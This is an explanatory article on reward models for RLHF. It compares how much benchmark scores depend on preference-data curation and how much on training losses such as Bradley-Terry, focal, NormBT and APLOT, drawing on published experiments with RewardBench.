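# Reward-model performance: how much comes from the preference data and how much from the training objective

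## What are a reward model's data and objective, and why are their effects hard to tell apart?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response. Language model developers use reward models for tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where no simple rule can check the answer the way a script can check a sum or test code. They collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model on those judgements, and then use its scores in place of the judges. The practice spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered through ChatGPT.

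In RLHF the language model under training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the score as at best a proxy for the real goal, which is why too much optimisation against it can backfire. According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), developers also use reward models to filter low-scoring examples out of training data and to improve a finished language model's answers. The simplest way to do the latter is best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

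Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores. Reinforcement learning with two reward models that rank responses identically can therefore produce different language models.

### From language model to score

To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model, called the base model. They add a small linear layer that converts the base model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, then fine-tune both on human or machine judgements.

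The usual unit of data is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a person, from another language model acting as judge, or from an automatic check such as whether a maths answer is right. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes human labelling in detail. For each prompt, three to five annotators compared two responses on a six-step scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. They could reject both responses as worthless but could not declare a tie, a rule meant to make them look for small differences. They also rated each response on its own, on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. These ratings, called attribute labels, suit a different kind of training from preference pairs.

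### The Bradley-Terry loss

A training objective turns the labels into a quantity for the optimiser to reduce. The standard one for preference pairs goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. Their model gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, where r can be any number, the chance depends only on the difference between the two values of r:

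P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model supplies the r values. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The score gap is 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same loss, because the scale has no fixed zero. The table shows how the probability and loss change with the gap. Its last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart during training.

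| Score gap | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The model learns much more from pairs it orders wrongly than from pairs it already orders correctly by a wide gap, which hardly affect it any more. This is sensible when the labels are right. But if an annotator mistakenly swaps the labels on a pair that the model had ordered correctly by a gap of 1, the gap becomes −1, and the pair affects the model almost three times as much as it would have with the correct labels. The damage from a labelling error therefore depends on the shape of the loss, which is one reason to expect the effects of data and objective to be hard to separate.

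Another objective, regression loss, is the squared error between the model's predicted rating of a single response and the human rating, so it needs attribute labels rather than pairs. Generative reward models write a judgement in text before giving a verdict, and their objective is the fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning target used to train them to do so. Many modified versions of the Bradley-Terry loss also exist, though Lambert judges that none has become the accepted best practice.

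### What curation covers

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) lists spam, bot-generated responses, inconsistent judgements and differences of taste among the problems with raw preference data. Labels from language models add their own biases. Developers address these problems before training through dataset curation, which covers choosing and mixing sources, filtering out bad pairs, cleaning up the rest and relabelling pairs whose labels look wrong.

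For every pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations closest to one another and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three lay more than two points apart, and every pair whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. These steps raised Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, since deleting disagreements raises agreement whatever the quality of the remaining pairs.

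Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with a much larger pool of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. They removed malformed entries, exact duplicates and any pair that shared a run of 13 tokens with a prompt from a test benchmark. Human annotators then checked a small portion, using search engines and language models. Language models labelled a larger portion, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. For the remaining tens of millions, the team compared the existing labels with the scores of reward models trained on the earlier portions, and kept, relabelled or discarded pairs accordingly. The curated set contained 26 million pairs. In an experimental variant, the team also restored some of the discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

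Curation can also weight pairs instead of simply keeping or discarding them. Driss and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight, which they learn by measuring how the pair affects performance on a small, trusted target set. A weight of zero removes the pair, and a weight of two is equivalent to including it twice. This makes more sense as curation than as a new objective, even though the weights appear in the loss function, because the loss on each pair is still Bradley-Terry and only the pair's influence changes. But the distinction is partly a matter of convention, so one paper may attribute to the loss a gain that another would attribute to the data.

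### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 keep score

Most claims that one reward model beats another rest on a benchmark score. The most common benchmark has been RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced as the first toolkit for testing reward models. Each of its 2,985 tasks has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores each response separately and wins the task if the chosen response scores higher, so random guessing earns 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not matter.

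The tasks fall into four categories. Chat (358 tasks) pairs clearly good answers with clearly worse ones. Chat Hard (456) uses trick questions and subtle differences. Safety (740) tests whether the model scores refusals above harmful answers, and helpful answers above needless refusals. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct maths and code with incorrect versions. Tasks count equally within each category, except in Reasoning, where maths tasks get extra weight so that maths and code each contribute half. The overall score is the plain mean of the four category scores, so one Chat task affects it about as much as four average Reasoning tasks.

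The first version of the score also had a fifth part, Prior Sets, which was built from the test sets of older preference datasets and counted at half weight. ArmoRM, the top open model in Lambert and colleagues' original ranking, scored 89.0 overall with Prior Sets included, but the mean of its other four category scores is 90.8. Scores from papers written at different times can therefore differ by almost two points because of the scoring formula alone.

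RewardBench 2 is a newer and harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and focus), each prompt comes with four responses, only one of which is correct. The reward model must score that one highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on both whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and whether the margin between the two groups is bigger than the spread among the correct answers. The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts on precise instruction following count for as much as the 495 on focus.

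Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of that drop probably comes from the format. A model that scores the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. They are not fully independent, so the effect should be smaller, but a model that scores 93 on the original and 75 on RewardBench 2 is not necessarily bad at the newer questions.

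### Why published scores do not settle the matter

The best models on the leaderboard tend to differ from one another in everything at once, so comparing their datasets and losses doesn't show how much each contributed to their performance.

Liu and colleagues report RewardBench scores for three well-known models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) presented a model trained on a curated set of about 80,000 pairs, which many later developers have used. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on fewer than 7,000 human-labelled pairs and ratings of the same responses. The model card of the *INF Outcome Reward Model* describes a version of the Skywork data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues list the INF model among those with a modified loss.

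| Model | Base model | Preference data | Objective | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | About 80,000 curated pairs | Bradley-Terry | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 70 billion | 6,766 human-labelled pairs, plus ratings | Regression, then Bradley-Terry weighted by preference strength | 93.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 70 billion | The Skywork pairs, plus machine-made strength labels | Modified loss | 95.1 |

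The Skywork and Nemotron models have nearly the same score, although they share no base model, dataset or objective. A larger base model, cleaner labels or the choice of loss may have made up for a smaller dataset, and the scores are consistent with all of these explanations. (Wang and colleagues reported 94.1 for their model, so the two reported scores for that model differ by more than the scores of the two models.) INF-ORM scores 1.3 points higher than the Skywork model and shares its underlying pairs, but its base model is more than twice the size and from a different family, its labels carry extra information, and its loss is different.

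Comparing more reward models is less informative when many of them are related. The RewardBench leaderboard had 166 entries when Liu and colleagues examined it. They found that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had been fine-tuned on very similar training data. They read this as a sign that open preference data and open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. It also means that the top 20 are not independent tests, so a trait may be common among them because they inherited it rather than because it improves performance. The count of 16 combines shared base models with similar training data, so we can't use it to determine which of the two explains the leaders' rank.

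A better score, then, has at least four candidate causes.

One is the preference data: which prompts and responses went in, who labelled them, and what curation did to them afterwards.

The training objective is hard to vary by itself because different losses need different labels. Regression models train on ratings, while Bradley-Terry models train on preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that no earlier public dataset had both kinds of label, each collected for its purpose, for the same responses. Converting ratings into preferences is a poor substitute for collecting preferences directly. In their data, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, and conversion would lose all of those preferences. So comparing a published regression model with a published Bradley-Terry model usually means comparing two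 datasets as well.

The base model can also affect a reward model, separately from the preference data and the training objective. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama, including a pair that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference between the two families persisted. Reward models can therefore differ even when their preference data and fine-tuning process are identical. The study measured values rather than accuracy, so it does not show how much the base model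 affects benchmark scores.

Finally, the benchmark may favour a model because the model's training data resembles the test, its developers picked the version that scored best, or the test rewards something other than good judgement.

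## How much does performance change when only the loss changes?

If the preference pairs and the base model stay the same, replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with another loss that compares the scores of the two responses usually changes a benchmark average by about two points or less. Researchers report larger differences, but those mostly come from losses that judge each response separately, or from comparisons in which something besides the loss changed.

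### Eight losses on the same pairs

*Skywork-Reward* reports the most direct test. It trained Gemma 2 27B on its set of about 80,000 curated preference pairs with eight different losses and evaluated the resulting models on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
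| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error (MSE) | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The top five losses score within half a point of one another. The developers concluded that Bradley-Terry has the best balance across categories, but its lead depends entirely on Chat, the smallest category. Averaged over the other three, Bradley-Terry scores 93.2, behind the temperature version (93.6), focal loss (93.4) and focal loss with penalty (93.3). The table is good evidence that none of the alternatives helps much, but weaker evidence that Bradley-Terry is the best loss.

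The comparison may also favour Bradley-Terry slightly. The Bradley-Terry scores match those of the released Skywork model in every category, so the other losses were compared with a finished model. The paper gives a single learning rate for the 27B model and describes no separate tuning for each loss. The data may also favour Bradley-Terry, because the developers kept some of the safety pairs on the basis that an earlier version of their reward model already ordered them correctly, and that version presumably used Bradley-Terry too.

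### How each loss treats a pair

The losses differ in how strongly they push the two scores apart at a given score gap. In the table below, d is the score gap and p = σ(d) is the predicted preference for the chosen response. The push is again the slope of the loss, with a positive number widening the gap and a negative one narrowing it. *Skywork-Reward* does not report the extra settings that some losses need, so the table uses illustrative values of γ = 2 for the focal losses, a margin m of 1, a temperature T of 2, and t = −1 for the tempered log.

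| Loss | Formula | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log p | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| With temperature | −log σ(d/T) | 0.311 | 0.250 | 0.189 | 0.091 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 0.768 | 0.298 | 0.053 | 0.0003 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(p − 0.5, 0))^γ log p | 0.731 | 0.500, then 1.193 just above 0 | 0.210 | 0.001 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
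| Margin MSE | (d − m)² | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Tempered log | (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t) | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.043 |

How a loss distributes its gradient among preference pairs matters more than the overall size of the numbers in a row. The Skywork developers used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling the whole loss would hardly change training.

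Focal loss, which is common in image classification, concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong. With these settings, a pair scored in the wrong order by a margin of 1 gets about 15 times the gradient of a pair scored in the right order by the same margin, compared with 2.7 times under Bradley-Terry. That should help if the misordered pairs are difficult and hurt if their labels are wrong. The version with a penalty treats misordered pairs exactly as Bradley-Terry does, but gives a much larger gradient to pairs just above a tie, which discourages the model from giving both responses nearly equal scores.

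Hinge loss is zero once a pair's gap reaches the margin. Margin MSE also penalizes larger gaps, so if a model correctly scores an excellent answer 3 points above a terrible one, training pushes the difference down toward 1. Margin MSE targets the same gap for every pair, however different the responses are, which may be why its score drops to 90.2 on Chat, where the answers differ clearly in quality.

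The tempered log has the opposite bias from focal loss. Its gradient is smaller for a misordered pair than for one the model already orders correctly by a small gap. This offers some protection against wrong labels, but the model also learns less from difficult pairs. The RewardBench results fit this pattern, with the best Chat score of the eight (96.4) and a Chat Hard score four points below Bradley-Terry's.

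Adding a temperature changes very little in principle. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves its rankings unchanged, and the doubled scores have exactly the same loss at T = 2 as the original scores have under plain Bradley-Terry. The two losses therefore have the same best attainable ranking and differ only in how training reaches it. Yet their results in the Chat category differ by 1.5 points, or about five tasks, so the order of the top few losses is weak evidence that one is better than another.

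### Why pointwise cross-entropy did badly

The one large drop in the Skywork experiment came from treating the task as ordinary classification. Pointwise cross-entropy takes each response separately and trains the model to call it chosen or rejected:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected))

This loss is low only if the chosen response scores well above zero and the rejected response well below it, so zero acts as a single threshold for every prompt. Suppose the model gives the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 4. The ranking is correct, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313. The pointwise loss is about 4.02, nearly all of it from the rejected response, because a score of 4 amounts to 98% confidence that the response is a chosen one. Subtracting 4.5 from both scores would cut the pointwise loss to 0.95 without changing the ranking.

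The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels. A pointwise model has to learn this prompt-dependent part. In principle it can, since it reads the prompt and could estimate how good a response must be to win there. But the data usually contain only one pair per prompt, and learning this part doesn't improve the ranking.

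The make-up of the Skywork data suggests why Chat scores fell most. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. For each Magpie prompt, a Llama model wrote five responses, another reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. A rejected response can therefore still be decent, just worse than the chosen one. The safety pairs instead contrast refusal with compliance, and a classifier can judge whether a response refuses a harmful request without seeing the alternative. Pointwise cross-entropy had the best Safety score of the eight losses, at 94.0, but its Chat score fell by 20.9 points, which accounts for 5.2 of the 6.2 points it lost overall.

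### Where classification beats Bradley-Terry

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, got the opposite result with essentially the same loss. They argue that Bradley-Terry may solve a harder problem than necessary, because it estimates probabilities when best-of-N needs only the ranking. They instead train a standard classifier to predict whether a single response won its comparison, and use its raw output, before conversion to a probability, as the reward.

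They tested this by converting each prompt and response into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers from a language model, and training only a small model on top, instead of fine-tuning a language model as the reward model. They compared three versions: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network with the classification loss, and a classifier made of decision trees. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and the responses came from six language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

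The experiment used simulated annotators. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the true reward of each response, and the chance of a correct label rose with the difference in reward between the two responses being compared. Varying how steeply that chance rose gave error rates between 5% and 38%. For the final test, each trained reward model chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the golden model measured the improvement.

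The classification models generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse. They also did better when Sun and colleagues varied the number of annotations from 5,000 to 40,000. But the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

That exception partly reconciles the two studies. The Skywork pairs were heavily curated, and if fewer than a tenth of their labels are wrong, the simulations would also favour Bradley-Terry. A shared threshold is also easier to learn in the simulations, where each model handled one kind of task, a single golden model labelled everything, and the test data resembled the training data. The Skywork models had to cover conversation, maths, code and safety, and learn from labels by people, GPT-4 and another reward model.

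The training differs too. With frozen embeddings, the loss can change only the small model on top, whereas the Skywork developers used each loss to train a 27-billion-parameter network. Nobody has varied these differences one by one, so it's unclear which matters most. The Skywork result is more relevant to someone fine-tuning a large model on clean, mixed data. Based on the simulations, it's reasonable to try classification on a narrow task with noisy labels and a small budget.

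### Modified Gemma models across seven benchmarks

A modified loss could help on benchmarks other than RewardBench. Liu and colleagues tested this by running existing reward models on seven benchmarks. Among the 27B models derived from Gemma 2, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original Skywork model. That model was version 0.2, which the Skywork developers retrained after removing pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench.

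| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (first version) | 93.8 | 75.8 | 70.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

Both variants beat the original on RewardBench, so anyone using only that benchmark would have counted the modifications as improvements. QRM, which uses quantile regression to predict a distribution of rewards, also beat the original on RewardBench 2. But on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of real-world task, QRM scored 53.4 and the original scored 69.4.

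Liu and colleagues caution that their finding applies only to this model series and not to all modifications. Even within the series, results vary: QRM is clearly behind, but LDL trails version 0.2 by only 0.2 points and beats the first version by 0.5.

Among the 8B models in the same results, whether the modified models look better depends on which original model they are compared with. Two modified models, QRM and URM, average 69.5 and 69.9, which is below the first 8B Skywork model at 70.1 but above version 0.2 at 69.1. The comparison shows that modified losses have not produced dependable gains in practice. It can't isolate the effect of a loss as the eight-loss experiment does, because these are finished models from different developers, some of whom started from a Skywork reward model rather than an ordinary language model.

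### Newer objectives that report gains

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report improvements over Bradley-Terry on ordinary pairs. The best-controlled case is NormBT, in *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025).

NormBT addresses an imbalance in how strongly different preference pairs affect reward-model training. The size of the update to the final scoring layer is the size of the Bradley-Terry loss's gradient with respect to the score difference, multiplied by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Two pairs with the same scoring error can therefore produce very different updates. One of the paper's examples has two nearly identical programs meant to find the largest prime factor of a number n. The correct one tests whether each candidate factor is prime, and the wrong one tests n instead. The model's representations of the two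 programs are close together, so the pair has little effect on training even if the model scores the wrong one higher.

NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between paired representations, divided by that pair's own distance. A pair half as far apart as the average gets a weight of two, and a pair twice as far apart gets a weight of a half. A running estimate of the average keeps the typical weight near one as training changes the representations. Some curation methods also weight pairs, but NormBT's weights change with the model as it learns, so it makes sense to treat NormBT as an objective.

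Xie and colleagues trained two small base models on two datasets of about 80,000 pairs each and searched for the best learning rate for plain Bradley-Terry.

| Base model | Preference data | Bradley-Terry | NormBT | Change in Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | +5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork v0.2 | 78.6 | 80.1 | +3.3 |
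| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork v0.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | +7.6 |

The average gains are between 1.2 and 1.7 points. They come mostly from the Reasoning category, as the theory predicts, because it has many pairs of nearly identical solutions. In a separate check with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds for each loss, the average gain was 1.46 points (±0.61). A NormBT model also scored higher than its Bradley-Terry counterpart on three other benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 (34.2 versus 30.1).

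The main doubt is whether this would carry over to stronger training set-ups. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser that applies gradients without rescaling them. The baselines are also weak. The Llama 3B model reached 80.3 with Bradley-Terry, while the Skywork developers got 93.1 from an 8B Llama model trained on the same decontaminated data with AdamW, though part of that gap is due to model size. AdamW would help where updates are too small overall, but it would not remove the imbalance between pairs in a batch, because it rescales their combined gradient.

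The results were sensitive to the size of the updates. Without the running average, NormBT scored 67.8 on Gemma 2B with Unified-Feedback, well below plain Bradley-Terry. Xie and colleagues warn that their method could amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicate responses, because the label may be arbitrary when two answers barely differ.

The same paper also tests batch sum-to-zero regularisation, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2025. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a penalty that holds the scores in each training batch around zero, to stop them becoming extreme. With the same base model and pairs, it scored 72.23 against 72.25 for plain Bradley-Terry, doing slightly better on Safety and slightly worse on Reasoning. The developers of a competing method ran this test, and they describe a learning-rate search for several other alternatives but not for this one. RewardBench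 checks only the order of two scores, so it would miss any benefit from keeping them in a sensible range.

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also targets similar-looking pairs, but does so by subtracting a margin μ from the score gap d inside the loss, giving −log σ(d − μ). With a margin of 0.5, a pair with a gap of 1 gets a push of 0.378 instead of 0.269. The margin is larger when the responses are similar and the model's scores for them are close. The method sets μ by comparing all the chosen and rejected responses in a batch using optimal transport, which matches one collection of items to another with the smallest total mismatch.

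Their largest reported gain is on Gemma 2B with 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, where APLOT scores 74.1 on RewardBench and plain Bradley-Terry scores 64.5. But Li and colleagues took the baseline score from an earlier paper instead of training the baseline themselves. Plain Bradley-Terry averaged 68.2 in the five-seed check by Xie and colleagues, which also used 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The training methods differ, but a baseline at that level would reduce the gain from 9.6 points to 5.9.

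The results on the Skywork pairs are less impressive. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, APLOT reached 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of the Skywork model trained with Bradley-Terry. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style, APLOT scored higher, 71.7 to 70.1. The headline score of 94.4 comes from training the finished Skywork model further with APLOT. No comparison model received the same extra training with plain Bradley-Terry, so the extra training could account for some or all of the gain. The "BT-RM" model listed at 91.8 in the same table does not appear to be a suitable baseline either, because its scores match those of a model that the Skywork developers trained on their full collection of 378,000 pairs, before filtering.

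In a more useful experiment, Li and colleagues added errors to 20% of the labels in a sample of 20,000 Skywork pairs. Average accuracy on three test sets was 76.2 with APLOT and 72.4 with Bradley-Terry. Most of the difference came from HHH-Alignment, where APLOT scored 8.9 points higher. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, it scored only 0.3 points higher. A simpler modification, PosReg, averaged 75.2, so optimal transport itself may add only about a point.

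*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model's output as well as the loss. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model is a language model prompted to rate a response from 1 to 9, and the output is the probability of each digit. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the chosen response gets a higher digit than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one a 6 or a 7. The chosen response gets the higher digit in three of the four equally likely combinations and ties in the fourth, so the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.288. After training, the reward is the probability-weighted average of the digits.

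The paper advertises improvements of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but those models had different base models and training data. A closer comparison replaces the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowers performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. A second comparison uses a 7B Qwen model and role-playing data. Its overall score averages pairwise accuracy with three measures of whether the model can pick out good and bad responses from a larger set. Bradley-Terry gets 63.5 and the ordinal loss 64.3. (A further variant does better still, but it needs additional quality labels.)

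The table sets out how closely each baseline matched the new method.

| New objective | Same pairs? | Same starting model? | Tuning of the Bradley-Terry baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormBT | Yes | Yes | Learning-rate search | +1.2 to +1.7 |
| Batch sum-to-zero, as tested by Xie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Learning-rate search | 0.0 |
| Ordinal, 32B ablation | Yes | Yes | Not reported with the result | +1.1% to +2.1% |
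| Ordinal, role-play only | Yes | Yes | Not reported with the result | +0.8 |
| APLOT on Unified-Feedback | Same source and number | Yes | Scores copied from another paper | +9.6 |
| APLOT on Skywork pairs | Yes | Yes | Published Skywork model | −0.4 |
| APLOT, further training | Yes | No, starts from the finished Skywork model | No extra training for the baseline | +1.9 |

In comparisons that used the same pairs and starting models, a new objective improved performance by between zero and about two points. Such a gain can be worthwhile, especially when the change takes almost no work to implement, as with NormBT. But in the role-play experiment, adding an equal number of general-purpose pairs to the role-playing ones raised the Bradley-Terry model's score from 63.5 to 66.3. That 2.8-point gain is more than three times what the ordinal loss achieved on the role-playing data alone.

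## How much does performance change when only the preference data change?

Replacing the preference data while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss and the base model can change a benchmark average by 5 to 10 points, several times what the new losses gained on equal terms. But filtering alone may add only a point, and a dataset that is clearly better on one benchmark may be no better on another. The largest gains have come from correcting wrong labels with human help.

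### Three datasets, one loss

*Skywork-Reward* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B on three datasets, always with the Bradley-Terry loss. Preference 700K is a mixture of eight public sources compiled by another team, RLHFlow. *Skywork-Reward* compiled the 378K set from seven public datasets and selected the 80K set from it.

| Base model | Preference data | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
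|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 700K | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 378K | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80K | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 700K | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 378K | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80K | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Training on the smallest dataset instead of the largest raises the score by 5.6 points on Llama and 5.7 on Gemma. Most of this gain comes from using different sources, although the developers summarise it as quality over quantity. Moving from the RLHFlow mixture to the unfiltered 378K collection adds 4.9 and 4.5 points, while filtering that collection down to 80K adds only 0.7 and 1.2.

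Chat Hard accounts for nearly all of the difference. It rises by about 20 points on both base models, adding about 5 points to the overall average. One likely reason is OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs in the Skywork collection whose rejected responses look well made but contain specific errors. Chat Hard tests whether a model can reject similar responses, and OffsetBias is not one of the sources of the RLHFlow mixture. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining the model without OffsetBias.

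### How the developers chose the 80,000 pairs

The synthetic Magpie datasets made up about 93% of the 378K collection. Each Magpie pair came with scores from an older reward model, ArmoRM. The developers averaged the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and ranked the pairs by that average, which favours pairs where both responses are good.

ArmoRM often scored responses from Llama 3 8B higher than those from the 70B models. The developers took this to be a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B model's pairs and 0.05 from those of Llama 3 70B's pairs. They then kept the top 30% of maths pairs, the top 30% of code pairs and the top 10% of everything else. This left only 42 pairs from the 8B model. Maths made up half of the selected Magpie pairs and code another 14%.

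For safety, the developers used WildGuardMix, which contains harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and compliant answers. An early version of their reward model already handled the ordinary prompts well, so they dropped those and kept the adversarial ones, which are written to trick a model. Training on all the adversarial pairs hurt general performance more than it helped safety, so they kept only the pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly. This filter removes mislabelled pairs but also difficult pairs with correct labels, and the experiment doesn't show which kind hurt general performance.

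The gains from filtering came from Chat and Chat Hard. The Reasoning score fell by 0.3 points on Llama and 0.6 on Gemma, despite the emphasis on maths and code. Filtering also cut Magpie's share of the data from 93% to 73%, so the human-labelled pairs and OffsetBias had more influence on training. This may have mattered more than the quality of the remaining Magpie pairs.

The number of training updates is one of two other things that varied in this comparison. The developers write that they trained for two epochs (full passes through the data) on the 378K set to match the updates used for the other two sets. But at their batch size of 128, two epochs take about 5,900 updates on 378,000 pairs and only about 1,300 on 80,000. The smaller set did better with less training, so extra updates can't explain its lead, though the larger sets might have done better with a different schedule.

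The other factor is how closely the data resemble the test. RewardBench measures maths, code, safety and tricky chat questions, and some of the 80K set's prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. The scores therefore reflect both the quality of the pairs and their fit to RewardBench. For a later version, the developers did more checking by hand and with several language models, cut the set to 66,000 pairs, and reached 94.9 with Llama and 96.3 with Gemma. They did not release those models because they could not tell whether the gain was real or due to overfitting.

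### The same data on seven benchmarks

Liu and colleagues later trained a reward model on each of 39 open preference datasets, using the same method each time, and tested the models on seven benchmarks. The table compares the model trained on one of these datasets, Preference 700K, with the released Skywork 8B model, which was trained on the decontaminated 80K set. The comparison is inexact because the Skywork model had its own training settings.

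| Benchmark | Preference 700K | Skywork 80K, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.6 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| PPE Preference | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| RMB | 69.1 | 66.6 |
| RM-Bench | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| JudgeBench | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Average | 68.7 | 69.1 |

The curated 80K set leads the unselected 700K set by more than seven points on both versions of RewardBench but trails it on the other five benchmarks, and its average lead is 0.4 points. The 80K set is still the better choice for training a reward model for tasks like those in RewardBench, but the original experiment can't support the broader claim that 80,000 selected pairs are better than 700,000 unselected ones.

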